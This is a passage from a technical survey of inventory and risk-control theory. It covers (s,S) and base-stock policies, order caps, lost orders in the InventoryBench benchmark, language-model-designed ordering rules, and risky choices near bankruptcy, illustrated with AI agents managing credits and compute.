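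Each period thus has its own pair $(s_n, S_n)$. Iglehart's *Optimality of (s, S) Policies in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Inventory Problem* bounds these pairs and shows that a limiting pair is optimal when the process never ends. It also gives similar results for when deliveries take time. In *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (2016), Feinberg credits Zabel with closing gaps in Scarf's proof, and Beyer and Sethi with closing gaps in Iglehart's proof and in a parallel proof by Veinott and Wagner. Zabel's *A Note on the Optimality of (S, s) Policies in Inventory Theory* also shows that costs need not be differentiable, as long as the expected holding and shortage cost is convex.

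If several products share one order fee, the reorder point becomes a region of stock combinations. Gallego and Sethi review proofs that, provided no product starts above its target, the agent should order every product up to its target when stocks are in that region. As with machines that share a repair visit, separate limits for each product cannot, in general, replace the region.

### Limits on the size of an order

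The theorem assumes that the agent can order any amount. Suppose instead that an order can contain at most 10 units, and that demand will be 8 units this period and 6 the next. Each order costs 9, each unit held over costs 1, and each unit owed costs 20.

With 4 units in stock, the agent should order 10, which covers both periods at a cost of 15. Two separate orders would cost 18. With 3 units, ordering 10 would leave it one unit short next period, and the second order would bring the total cost to 23. Ordering 5 now and 6 later costs only 18. The agent should therefore order less with 3 units than with 4. The natural adaptation of an (s,S) rule is to order up to 14, or as close to it as the limit allows. This rule would order 10 in both cases, which is too much when the agent has 3 units.

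Rossi, Chen and Tarim (2023), in *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints*, trace that adaptation to a 1972 conjecture by Wijngaard, which counterexamples soon disproved. The rule can fail when orders carry both a fee and a size limit. Without the fee, ordering as close to the target as possible is optimal. With both, thresholds still determine part of the optimal policy. The agent should never order when stock is above some level $Y$, and should always order the maximum when stock is below $Y$ by at least the size of a full order.

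Between these levels, Rossi and colleagues show that the best policy is a list of pairs $(s_k, S_k)$, provided that whenever ordering is best at one stock level, it is also best at every lower one. The example has two pairs. From stocks of 4 to 7, the agent orders up to 14, and from lower stocks it orders up to 8, or as close to 8 as the limit allows. They also settle a long-standing question by constructing a case where this condition fails, and the agent should order at one stock level but wait at a lower one. Such cases were extremely rare in their experiments. The list never needed more than six pairs, and the simple adaptation with one pair also performed well.

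### When owing is cheaper than buying

The theorem can also fail if shortages cost too little. Suppose that a unit costs $c = 10$ to buy and $b = 3$ per period to owe. Owing it forever costs $3/(1-\gamma)$ in today's terms, which is less than 10 if $\gamma$ is below 0.7, so an agent that discounts the future this heavily should never order. Feinberg and Liang (2016), in *Structure of Optimal Policies to Periodic-Review Inventory Models with Convex Costs*, prove that over an infinite horizon, never ordering is optimal if $\gamma \le 1 - b/c$, and an (s,S) rule is optimal otherwise. If owing a unit for one period costs more than buying it, the cut-off is negative and an (s,S) rule is always optimal.

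A fixed end date brings the problem back for patient agents. With $\gamma = 0.9$, owing a unit costs 8.1 over three periods and 10.3 over four. Feinberg and Liang's theorem then implies that the agent should follow an (s,S) rule until the last three periods and then order nothing, however many units it owes. If each period is a day and the task ends on Friday, the agent would buy nothing from Wednesday on. Its owner can prevent this by charging the agent for whatever it still owes at the end. Feinberg notes that a suitable final cost makes (s,S) rules optimal again.

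### A penalty for running out at all

So far, each missing unit has added the same amount to the cost of a shortage. That cost can also be a lump sum $P$, the same whether the agent is short by one unit or a hundred. For example, a drone that runs out of charge crashes however little charge it lacked. This penalty adds $P \cdot \Pr(D > y)$ to the expected cost, and that term need not be convex.

Suppose a provider suspends an agent's account if its credits run out. A suspension costs 100, plus 2 for each missing credit. Credits cost 1 each, a top-up carries a fee of 18, and only one period remains. The agent will need 2 credits with probability 80% and 10 credits with probability 20%.

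| Credits held | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of topping up to 10 | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105.2 | 27 | top up |
| 2 | 23.2 | 26 | wait |
| 5 | 22 | 23 | wait |
| 7 | 21.2 | 21 | top up |
| 9 | 20.4 | 19 | top up |

An agent with 9 credits can remove the remaining 20% risk by buying one credit, so the top-up is worth its fee. An agent with 5 credits faces almost the same expected loss but would have to buy five credits to remove it. The best policy is to top up when the agent has 0 or 1 credits, wait when it has 2 to 6, and top up when it has 7 to 9.

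The failure comes from the gap between the two possible demands. Aneja and Noori (1987), in *The Optimality of (s, S) Policies for a Stochastic Inventory Problem*, claimed that with a lump-sum penalty, an (s,S) rule is optimal whenever the demand density never rises, meaning that larger demands are never more likely than smaller ones. *Optimality Conditions for an (s, S) Policy* later showed that their proof doesn't work, because a function they took to be $K$-convex is concave over part of its range. It gives a replacement proof that treats the problem as one of lost sales. The paper's motivating case is a bank branch that has run out of a foreign currency and covers the shortage with a rush order, so its stock never falls below zero.

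For that version, a sufficient condition follows from differentiating the expected cost twice. Let $f$ be the demand density and $f'$ its slope, and let an emergency unit cost $b$, on top of the lump sum $P$. An (s,S) rule is optimal if, for every $y \ge 0$,

$$(b + h - \gamma c)\, f(y) \ \ge\ P f'(y)$$

If the density never rises and $b + h \ge \gamma c$, this condition holds for every $P$, so Aneja and Noori's assumption about demand is sufficient here, although their proof was insufficient. Exponential demand satisfies the assumption, as does demand spread evenly between zero and a maximum. If demand instead follows a bell curve with mean 10 and standard deviation 3, the condition holds only for $P$ up to 0.9 times $(b+h-\gamma c)$, which is too small to represent a disaster.

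Convexity is a stronger requirement than the (s,S) form needs, however. Tijms, in *The optimality of (s, S) inventory policies in the infinite period model*, proves that an (s,S) rule is optimal over an infinite horizon if the expected holding and shortage cost has a single valley. Suppose that customers wait, and that the agent pays $P$ in every period that ends with units owed. With $F(y)$ the probability that demand is at most $y$, the slope of the expected cost is

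$$hF(y) - b\,(1-F(y)) - P f(y)$$

Dividing by $f(y)$ shows that this changes sign only once if $F/f$ never falls and $(1-F)/f$ never rises. The second requirement is the increasing failure rate from the machine problem, with demand in place of lifetime. Uniform, exponential and normal demand meet both requirements, so an agent facing any of them can minimise its long-run average cost with an (s,S) rule, however large the lump sum $P$ is. *On the (s,S) policy with fixed inventory holding and shortage costs* (1991) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for problems with lump-sum costs for both holding stock and running short, and works it out for uniform, exponential, normal and gamma demand.

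### Balances, batteries and spare capacity

The theorem applies almost unchanged to an agent that pays for its tools from a prepaid account. Suppose the agent spends 100 dollars a day, and each top-up needs a person's approval, which takes 15 dollars' worth of their time. Each dollar left at the end of a day adds 0.3 cents of expected theft, because someone could steal the account key and spend it. Buying enough for $n$ days then costs $15/n$ dollars per day in approvals and $0.15(n-1)$ in expected theft. The total is lowest at $n=10$, so the agent should top up to 1,000 dollars when the balance no longer covers the next day's spending. If approvals were free, it would buy 100 dollars' worth every morning. If they take several days, the reorder point must also cover spending during the wait.

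For a robot, the stock is battery charge and the fixed cost is the detour to the charger. The theorem still holds when the battery has a maximum charge, because the maximum limits the stock level, not the order size. The agent can assign infinite cost to levels above the maximum, and $G_n$ stays $K$-convex. A cap on the energy each robot can draw per visit does limit the order size, so the problems in the capacity example can appear.

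Unlike ordinary stock, spare computing capacity isn't used up but shrinks when machines or worker programs fail. A larger pool suffers more failures, so the "demand" depends on how much the agent orders, which the standard proof doesn't allow for. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *The optimality of (s, S) hiring policies in workforce planning*, study a mathematically identical problem, in which each employee resigns independently with the same probability and every round of recruitment has a fixed cost. They prove that $K$-convexity still holds and that an (s,S) rule is optimal in every period, even if resignation rates and staffing needs change over time.

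An agent that keeps a pool of worker programs running can therefore use a threshold rule to restart them in batches, as long as they crash independently. The result also requires the shortage penalty to grow with each missing worker, so it doesn't cover a service that fails completely when the pool drops below a minimum.

### When running out ends the process

Suppose now that the first shortage ends everything, at a final cost $M$. In the emergency-supply version, the agent paid a lump sum $P$ and carried on with an empty stock, at a future cost of $\gamma V(0)$. The two problems have the same Bellman equation if

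$$P = M - \gamma V(0)$$

so a final stop acts like a lump-sum penalty equal to the difference between stopping for good and carrying on with nothing in stock. If the agent would have earned money by carrying on, $V(0)$ is negative and the penalty is larger than $M$. The owner can't fix this penalty in advance, because it depends on how well the agent would have done afterwards.

The condition on demand also becomes stricter. Being short by one unit now ends the process just as being short by ten does, so the cost per missing unit, $b$, drops out and the condition becomes $(h-\gamma c)f(y) \ge Pf'(y)$. Holding a unit for one period usually costs less than buying one, which makes the left side negative, so the density must now fall fast enough rather than just never rise. Uniform demand fails this test. Exponential demand with mean $\mu$ passes if $P \ge (\gamma c - h)\mu$, which holds whenever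 the loss $P$ exceeds the price of an average period's demand.

If demand in one period can never exceed some amount $d$, the agent can rule out a shortage, which simplifies the mathematics. Assigning infinite cost to every level $y$ below $d$ keeps $G_n$ $K$-convex for any demand pattern, so the original theorem applies. The reorder point is then exactly $d$, because an agent that can cover the worst case this period gains nothing by ordering now, while waiting one period saves holding costs and postpones the fee. In the example with credits, the agent would top up whenever it had fewer than 10, and the gap in its ordering rule would disappear. For a robot, $d$ has to include the energy needed to return to the charger.

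Without such a maximum, some risk remains in every period. If demand is exponentially distributed and the agent starts each period with stock equal to five times mean demand, it has a 0.67% chance of running out in each period and a 51% chance of lasting a hundred periods. Starting with ten times mean demand raises its chance of lasting that long to 99.5%.

A reserve of that size may cost more than the agent has. If the agent must not run out of money, every purchase of stock reduces one reserve to build up another. *Should Start-up Companies Be Cautious?* studies this conflict for a new manufacturer that wants to maximise its chance of long-term survival. The company should buy components more cautiously than an established firm would, but not too cautiously. Its best purchasing policy doesn't become steadily more or less cautious as its capital grows.

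## Ordering stock when sales are lost and deliveries fail

With no fixed order fee, a base-stock rule remains optimal if orders arrive at once, even if customers buy elsewhere instead of waiting. It also remains optimal if deliveries take a fixed time and customers wait. If deliveries take time and customers leave, the rule is no longer optimal, because the best order depends on when each outstanding order will arrive.

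### Why the total on order is not enough

Suppose customers want exactly 5 units a day, and an order placed this morning arrives in two days. Two shops each have 10 units, but shop A's are on the shelf and shop B's arrive tomorrow.

| | On the shelf | Arriving tomorrow | Left in two days if customers wait | Left in two days if customers leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shop B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

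If customers wait, shop B owes 5 units tonight and hands them over tomorrow, so both shops run out in two days and should each order 5. If customers leave, shop B loses today's 5 sales and still has 5 units in two days, so it should order nothing.

A base-stock rule depends only on the inventory position, which is the stock on the shelf plus everything on order, minus anything owed. With a target of 15, it orders 5 in both shops, as if shop B's lost sales had used up stock. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any sequence of demands, the shortfall the textbook rule calculates exceeds the true one by exactly the number of sales lost before the order arrives.

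The state therefore has to list every outstanding order, and the number of possible states grows quickly with the delivery delay. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, uses test problems with an average demand of 5 and orders of 0 to 15 units. With a delay of four periods, there are 4,096 possible lists of outstanding orders, and a computer finds the exact optimum in about ten seconds. With a delay of ten periods, there are about 69 billion lists, not counting the stock on the shelf.

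### Caps and projections

Simple rules come close to the optimum in two extreme cases. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) reviews proofs that a base-stock rule approaches the optimum as the penalty for a lost sale grows. The shop then holds so much stock that it almost never loses a sale, so it hardly matters whether customers would have waited. As the delivery delay grows, ordering the same amount every period approaches the optimum, because today's stock is a poor guide to what the shop will need when the order arrives.

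The capped base-stock rule covers both extremes. With $I$ units on the shelf and $Q$ on order, it orders

$$\min\{\,b,\ (S - I - Q)^+\,\}$$

where $(z)^+$ is $z$ or zero, whichever is larger. With a very high cap $b$, this is an ordinary base-stock rule. With a very high target $S$, the shop orders $b$ every period. In between, the cap prevents the shop from placing a huge order to refill an empty shelf when the sales it was meant for will be gone before it arrives. According to Baek, the best rule of this kind provably never costs more than 2.33 times the optimum. It usually does far better than that, and researchers often use it as the simple rule to beat.

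Another option is a projected-inventory rule, which keeps a single target but applies it to the stock the shop can expect to have left just before today's order arrives, allowing for sales it will lose in the meantime. The shop orders enough to raise this projection to the target. In the example, the projection is 0 for shop A and 5 for shop B, so a target of 5 gives the right order in both. This is still a threshold rule, although nobody has proved that it is optimal when demand is random.

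### What the full list of orders is worth

If the planner knows the demand distribution and every order arrives, a complicated policy can beat a capped base-stock rule only by using the list of outstanding orders better. The possible gain seems to be a few percent.

Gijsbrechts and colleagues trained neural networks on such problems with A3C, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The networks matched the best existing rules but needed a lot of tuning. According to Baek, testing one training configuration took about 24 hours of processor time, and the tuning procedure tried about 250 configurations. With short delays, the networks still did worse than a capped base-stock rule. With longer delays, they initially did better than the standard rules. The researchers then noticed that a trained network alternated between two order sizes. They turned this pattern into a two-parameter rule that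 orders $r$ units with a fixed probability and $r+1$ otherwise, and the rule performed as well as the network.

Language models can now write such rules. Baek gave GPT-5.6 Sol a description of the lost-sales problem, without naming any known policy, and asked for one program that would work for any fixed delay and cost. For delays of five to ten periods, the program's policies cost 2.5% to 4.1% less than the best tuned simple rule. On the six problems with a known optimum, their cost was within 0.14% of it. GPT-5.1, released eight months earlier, wrote a program whose policies cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum on those six problems.

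GPT-5.6 Sol's program was a projected-inventory rule plus an adjustment for how uncertain the projection is. That adjustment lowered costs by only 0.45% on average compared with a plain projected-inventory rule. Most of the gain over a capped base-stock rule therefore probably came from the projection, which researchers already knew about but had left out of the original comparison.

Much larger savings usually mean that the comparison used a weaker rule. In *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models*, Yang, Baxi and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose ordering formulas and a numerical optimizer set their parameters. After ten rounds, the best formulas cost 30% less on average than optimized base-stock rules on 30 lost-sales problems. Three of them, with their parameters reset for each case, saved about 22% on 10,064 new problems. But an uncapped base-stock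 rule is known to perform poorly on such problems, and the winning formulas mostly combined order caps, thresholds and reduced weight for stock still on its way. Formulas did substantially worse when the language model set their parameters itself.

### Policies trained on sales records

Real shops don't know the demand distribution. They have data on past sales, prices, holidays and promotions, which a trained policy can use to predict demand.

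Madeka and colleagues introduced an influential method at Amazon in 2022. It assumes that a shop's orders don't change what customers want, so a simulator can replay past demand under any policy and calculate what that policy would have earned. The simulator can also calculate how a small change in each of the policy network's parameters would have affected those earnings, and training uses these results directly to adjust the parameters. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training this way leaves essentially one setting to tune, and that the method succeeded in experiments at Amazon.

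Maggiar and colleagues applied the method to several classic problems, including lost sales with delays. They trained one network across many products and gave it only the past data that a real shop would have. The network matched or outperformed the established rules, and its policies had many of the properties that theorists had proved for optimal ones. They then built such properties into training, such as ordering less when there is more stock. In a test with realistic demand, this made the policy more reliable on new data.

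Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, go further and build the base-stock formula into the policy. Their network sets a target from the state and about 190 features of the product and the date, and the order is that target minus total stock. This makes sensible policies easier to find without ruling any out, because some target gives every possible order. A further formula ties the output to recent and forecast demand.

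They tested this on data from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, training on 50,000 product histories and testing on 5,000 later ones. The company valued a one-point fall in the share of days that end out of stock as much as holding stock for about two fewer days. On that scale, DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, did 13.2 points worse without the two formulas than with both. Without any formula, a version of the Amazon method did 1.5 points worse than the best DDPG policy, and adding the base-stock formula reduced the gap to 0.8 points. The formulas therefore helped DDPG, which was hard to tune, much more than the Amazon method, which was easy to tune.

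The base-stock formula also improved performance in eight of nine simulated cases. With it, another algorithm, PPO, needed only 7 configurations instead of 32 to overtake the Amazon method. However, the simulated customers waited for late stock, so the design of these tests favored the formula.

By October 2025, Alibaba was using the trained policy for all of the more than one million product-warehouse combinations it manages on its Tmall platform. In a pilot on 10% of imported products, turnover was 9.5 days faster relative to the other products. The company had chosen those products because their stock levels were a problem, so some of that improvement might have happened anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, turnover was one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones than in a simulation of the old system, with no noticeable change in stockouts. The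 old system mixed earlier learned policies with forecasts fed into an optimizer, so these results don't show how the new policy would compare with a well-tuned capped base-stock rule.

### A rule, a language model or both

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple rule with language models that place orders themselves. Its benchmark, InventoryBench, has 1,320 instances, each of which follows one product for about 50 periods. In 720 of them, demand is synthetic, with ten patterns such as a sudden jump or a gradual decline. The other 600 use a year of sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M, with dates and product descriptions. Orders arrive at once, after four periods, or after a random delay of one to three periods, and in the random case about a quarter never arrive. The profit on a sale is 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding a unit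 for one period.

The agent starts with only five past demands. Its score is its profit divided by the profit from serving every customer with nothing ever left over, and a loss counts as zero. The researchers tested four methods:

- A capped base-stock rule sets its target from the average and spread of all past demand, and limits each order to about one period's demand plus a safety margin.
- A language model chooses every order itself.
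- A language model sees the rule's recommendation and may override it.
- A language model estimates future demand and the delay, and the rule calculates the order from those estimates.

The scores for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were as follows. All rows except the last two leave out the instances with random delays.

| Setting | Rule alone | Model alone | Model may override rule | Rule uses model's estimates |
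|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary demand | **0.802** | 0.653 | 0.771 | 0.780 |
| Seasonal synthetic demand | **0.676** | 0.585 | 0.644 | 0.661 |
| Rising trend | 0.626 | 0.749 | 0.761 | **0.791** |
| Falling trend | 0.521 | 0.597 | 0.600 | **0.657** |
| H&M products | 0.486 | 0.488 | 0.525 | **0.537** |
| Random delays and lost orders | 0.154 | 0.353 | **0.385** | 0.218 |
| All 1,320 instances | 0.445 | 0.494 | **0.538** | 0.501 |

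The instances without a delay show the value of forecasting alone, because there are no outstanding orders to track. In these instances, using Gemini's estimates instead of the rule's own averages raised the rule's score from 0.82 to 0.86 on synthetic demand and from 0.67 to 0.77 on H&M products. Gemini's estimates accounted for seasonal patterns, such as swimwear selling in spring. Gemini also detected within two periods that demand had jumped from about 100 to about 200, while the rule kept averaging in the old data. A statistical test for changes, such as the CUSUM rule, could have detected the jump too, but Baek and colleagues left such tests out because each demand pattern would need its own.

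The same tendency to infer patterns hurt the model's performance when demand was stationary. In one instance, demand had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 25, and it reached 145 in one period by chance. Gemini interpreted this as a shift in demand and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

With a four-period delay, Gemini alone scored 0.35 and the rule scored 0.43. Gemini had access to its past orders, so it had all the information needed to project future stock, but it tracked that stock poorly.

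It also barely reacted to the cost of running out. A shop that earns 19 times the holding cost on each sale should hold far more stock than one that earns only as much as the holding cost. With no delay, the ideal share of periods that end with stock left over is 95% for the first shop and 50% for the second. Delays and lost orders make those shares unattainable, but a good method should still leave the first shop with stock more often.

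| Profit per sale relative to holding cost | Rule alone | Rule uses model's estimates | Model may override rule | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 59% | 67% | 74% |
| 4 | 53% | 64% | 71% | 75% |
| 19 | 60% | 69% | 74% | 76% |

Costs had less effect on the size of the final order when the model had more control over it. Gemini working alone held a lot of stock in every case, which is expensive when leftover stock costs as much as a lost sale. With stationary demand, a four-period delay and the lowest profit margin, it scored 0.015 against the rule's 0.519. With the highest margin, the scores were almost equal, at 0.842 and 0.876. An agent that has to protect against a costly shortage shouldn't rely on a model like this to work out the size of the reserve from the costs in its prompt, since a formula can do that.

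### Orders that never arrive

The rule's worst results came from a bookkeeping error. It subtracts everything on order from its target and never stops counting orders that have been lost.

Suppose demand averages 100 units per period with a standard deviation of 25, the promised delay is two periods, and each sale earns four times the holding cost. The rule's target is then about 336 units. If two orders of 100 disappear, the rule still counts those 200 units as on their way, so it keeps only 136 real units in stock or on order, less than half of what it needs. Each further loss increases the shortfall, and the rule cannot correct its count because the missing orders never arrive.

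In one H&M instance, the rule recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on order. Gemini, which was allowed to override the rule, identified several shipments as overdue, calculated that only 390 units were still coming, and ordered 210. Better estimates couldn't fix the problem as long as the rule did the final subtraction. With random delays, they raised the rule's score only from 0.154 to 0.218, while letting Gemini override the rule raised it to 0.385.

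Not every model detected the lost orders. In the same setting, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.36 alone, but OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored only 0.18, barely better than the rule. People sometimes caught lost orders that a model had missed. In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, those who saw both the rule's and the model's recommendations averaged 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the same system without a person. In the instance where a quarter of orders never arrived, participants consistently ordered more than the model recommended.

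The rule is easy to fix once someone has identified the flaw. It could weight each outstanding order by its chance of still arriving. In the benchmark, delays of one, two and three periods and a lost order are all equally likely, so that chance is 3/4 when the shop places the order, 2/3 if it hasn't arrived after one period, 1/2 after two and zero after three. A shop that doesn't know these probabilities could estimate them from past deliveries. The researchers had told the language model about the flaw and asked it to override the rule when it detected lost orders, so its contribution was to work out which orders were missing, without needing a formula.

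### Using the model before the orders start

If a flaw needs fixing only once, a language model doesn't need to run in every period. SabreAgent, which Liu and colleagues developed at the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses a language model to help design the policy and then runs without the model. It scores 0.631 on InventoryBench, compared with 0.538 for the best earlier method, and leads in all six combinations of data source and delay.

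Most of the improvement comes from better conventional methods. SabreAgent combines several simple forecasts and gives more weight to those that have been accurate recently. When the delivery delay is fixed, it projects future stock by simulating demand and lost sales, then orders only enough to cover the shortfall. When delays are random, it simulates both demand and deliveries to set the parameters of each product's ordering rule.

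These parts alone score 0.618 with the ordering rule that the researchers first designed for random delays. The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made two additions that together raised the score by 0.014, about 15% of SabreAgent's lead. It drew a seasonal sales curve for each H&M product from its description. It also proposed 52 changes to the policy, of which the researchers kept one, a capped base-stock rule for random delays. Without the cap, a shop that has just written off a lost order would place a very large one to catch up, which might arrive together with other late deliveries. This took 674 calls to the model, compared with 64,200 for a method that calls it once per period.

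Liu and colleagues also calculated that a shop using a single fixed order-up-to level per product, chosen with hindsight, would score 0.589, higher than any of the ten earlier methods. This shows that the earlier methods lost more by setting the level badly than they would have lost by keeping a well-chosen level fixed, although no real agent could choose the level with hindsight. When the researchers gave their projection rule the true future demand, it achieved the best possible score in all four settings without random delays. This suggests that most of the remaining loss in those settings comes from forecasting, though it doesn't show that the rule is optimal when demand is uncertain.

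The size of SabreAgent's lead is somewhat uncertain because the researchers adjusted the form of one formula after seeing a mismatch on the benchmark itself, and they told the language model that random delays were the weak point. With random delays, SabreAgent may also have had better information. It uses the benchmark's running total of goods in transit to work out, one period later, whether an order has been lost. This works only if the total excludes lost orders, whereas the 936 units in the H&M example still included them. Better information about lost orders can't explain SabreAgent's lead with a fixed four-period delay, because no orders are lost in that setting. It scored 0.67 on synthetic demand and 0.44 on H&M products there, compared with 0.56 and 0.31 for the best earlier methods.

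The earlier language models were also weak by current standards. The ten public results from InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* that Liu and colleagues compared in September 2026 covered the original rule and three methods for each of Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini. Stronger models might track outstanding orders better and respond more to costs, but their skill at designing policies doesn't guarantee this. In *MerchantBench*, a 2026 simulation in which language models run an online shop for a year, the best of eight models ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. That task also involves suppliers and cash flow, so poor stock control may not be the main reason.

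Liu and colleagues tested having a language model adjust SabreAgent's orders every period on 124 instances. Even with a good rule in place, the only clear benefit came where deliveries were unreliable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the score by 0.010 for H&M products with random delays but lowered it by 0.030 for H&M products with a four-period delay. In the other four settings, the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

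### Requests that disappear in a queue

An AI agent that requests extra computers for a busy service can face the same problem. Each request takes hours to fill, users who find the service full go elsewhere, and the provider's queue sometimes drops a request without an error message. An agent that subtracts all its open requests from a target number of computers will gradually stop requesting them, as the rule in InventoryBench stopped ordering stock.

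The agent should instead estimate how much spare capacity it will have when a new request would be filled, and request enough to bring that up to a target. It should also cap each request and give open requests less weight as they age. A language model could set up the formula and estimate demand from product launches or holidays, while the formula calculates each request. The agent then needs the model again only when something happens that the formula doesn't allow for, such as the provider starting to fill only half of each request. It can detect this by comparing how many computers arrive with how many it expected.

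## Choosing between safe and risky actions near bankruptcy

When an agent's balance is low, avoiding risk is a good policy if the balance grows on average even when the agent is careful. This resembles the stock and maintenance rules, under which an agent protects itself as it approaches the limit by reordering when stock is low or replacing a part when wear is high. But if the balance shrinks whatever the agent does, the best policy can be to play safe until the money has almost run out and then gamble.

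### Two actions and a final zero

Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent with wealth $x$ that chooses between two actions at every step. The safe action changes its wealth by a fixed amount $g$. The risky action adds $w$ with probability $p$ and otherwise takes away $\ell$. Every change in wealth counts as a reward or a cost when it happens. If wealth reaches zero or less, the process ends with a penalty $P$. The Bellman equation for $x > 0$ is

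$$V(x) = \max\big\{\, g + \gamma V(x+g),\ \ p\,[w + \gamma V(x+w)] + (1-p)\,[-\ell + \gamma V(x-\ell)] \,\big\}$$

with $V(x) = -P$ for $x \le 0$. The agent is risk-neutral, so a unit lost counts exactly as much as a unit gained. Chen's two main examples both use a discount factor of 0.95:

| | Growing wealth | Shrinking wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | +1 | −16 |
| Risky action | +24 (65%) or −30 (35%) | +30 (40%) or −50 (60%) |
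| Average change from the risky action | +5.1 | −18 |
| Penalty for ruin | 100 | 100,000 |
| Best action close to zero | safe, up to 30 units | risky, up to 16 units |

Close to zero, an agent that compared only the average change in the next step would choose the wrong action in both examples. It would choose the risky action in the first, because 5.1 is more than 1, and the safe one in the second, because losing 16 is better than losing 18.

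Both optimal policies are threshold rules, but they point in opposite directions. Chen found them by solving the Bellman equation numerically for 495 sets of parameters, which is weaker support than the theorems behind control limits and (s,S) rules.

### Caution when wealth grows

With 30 units in the growth example, the safe action is worth about 59 and the risky one about 18. One safe step gives up 4.1 in average gain but brings the agent to 31 units, so if it then takes the risk and loses, it still has 1 unit. That position is worth about 29 because the agent can rebuild its wealth with safe steps. The same loss at 30 units would have ended the process with a penalty of 100.

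An agent that follows this policy never goes bankrupt, because it takes risks only when it has at least 31 units and the most it can lose is 30. Below 31, it gains one unit at a time. A worst-case check would give the same limit, as with the account in the first section that had to stay above 100.

Since the agent never incurs the penalty, its exact size doesn't matter as long as it is large enough to deter gambling, which in this example means at least about 32. With no penalty, the best policy is to gamble with 10 units, play safe with 28 and gamble again from 31 upward, which no single limit can express. An agent with very little wealth gambles because it would need up to 30 safe steps to reach the profitable region. At a discount factor of 0.95, income that starts 30 steps from now is worth only a fifth as much as income that starts now, so a 65% chance of getting most of the way there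 at once is more attractive.

A more patient agent has reason to play safe even without the penalty. When ruined, it also loses everything it would have earned afterward, as with a stock shortage that ends the process, and this loss grows with the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, playing safe up to 30 units is best even with $P = 0$.

The nearness of zero also affects the value function far above the limit. There the agent always takes the risk, and its value falls short of what it would be without a ruin level. Chen shows that this shortfall shrinks by a constant factor $z$ for every $w$ units of extra wealth. Comparing the future value lost through a failed risk with the future value gained through a successful one gives a ratio that approaches

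$$\bar\lambda = \frac{z^{-r} - 1}{1 - z}, \qquad \gamma\,[\,pz + (1-p)z^{-r}\,] = 1, \qquad r = \ell/w$$

In the growth example, $r$ is 1.25 and $z$ is about 0.60, so the ratio is about 2.23. That is close to 2.25, a well-known estimate of how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains, although Chen doesn't claim that ruin explains human behavior. Despite this ratio, the risky action remains best for a wealthy agent, at every level above 30, because the gains and losses in future value both become tiny far from zero.

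### Gambling when wealth shrinks

In the second example, an agent with 14 units is ruined on the next step if it plays safe. If it gambles, it has a 40% chance of reaching 44 units, enough for two more safe steps and then another gamble, so on average it lasts about three steps instead of one. With the penalty included, playing safe is worth −95,016 and gambling about −86,800.

With 17 units or more, a safe step doesn't end the process, and the agent does better by taking it and delaying the gamble. Chen uses the term "hail Mary" effect for gambling near ruin. In all 69 configurations with shrinking wealth, the risky action was best in the states nearest ruin.

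Random noise with a spread of up to half the largest loss barely changed the width of either zone. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, also found both zones without being given the transition probabilities. It needed 500,000 simulated episodes, in which it explored at random half the time and could go bankrupt any number of times. An agent with one real account can't learn this way, so it would need a simulator or a model of its finances.

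### How much depends on discounting and the penalty

When wealth shrinks on average under both actions, every policy eventually leads to ruin, so the agent that gambles at 14 units only postpones the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.95, delaying a penalty of 100,000 by one step reduces its discounted value by 5,000.

Without discounting, this benefit disappears. The changes in wealth then add up to the final balance minus the starting balance, and the agent receives the same penalty whatever it does. It can influence only how far below zero it ends up. From 14 units, a safe step leaves it 2 units below zero, while a gamble has a 60% chance of leaving it 36 units below, so the agent should take the safe step. If it could lose no more than it has, both actions would be equally good. Chen did not test any case without discounting.

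With discounting, the gamble still requires a large enough penalty. Suppose an agent plans to play safe until the end. Let $K = 16/(1-\gamma)$ be the discounted cost of losing 16 per step forever. With $n$ safe steps left before ruin, its position is worth

$$-K + (K - P)\gamma^n$$

If $P$ is smaller than $K$, having more steps left makes the agent worse off, because staying in business costs more than going bankrupt. The learned policy that let all six bearings fail had the same problem.

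With 14 units, gambling instead of playing safe costs 2 more on average now, and 40% of the time it replaces immediate ruin with three further safe steps. The gamble therefore pays if

$$0.4\,\gamma\,(P - K)(1 - \gamma^3) > 2$$

At a discount factor of 0.95, $K$ is 320 and the penalty has to exceed about 357. The penalty has to exceed about 17,700 at 0.999 and about 177,000 at 0.9999, which is more than the 100,000 that Chen used. So the result for shrinking wealth holds only if the agent is impatient enough, or the penalty large enough, for delay to be worth the extra losses. In the growth example, by contrast, caution gets stronger as the agent becomes more patient.

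Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because every policy would then have a value of minus infinity when wealth shrinks, and the Bellman equation couldn't rank the policies. An owner who wants the agent to keep operating as long as possible can instead maximize the expected number of steps before ruin. Gambling at 14 units is best under that objective, even without discounting.

### Bold play

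Gambling can also be the best choice without discounting or a penalty if the agent has a target to reach. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage analyzed this problem in their 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*. Suppose a gambler has 25 units and wants to maximize the probability of reaching 100 before going broke. The gambler can stake any amount up to the current balance on a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it.

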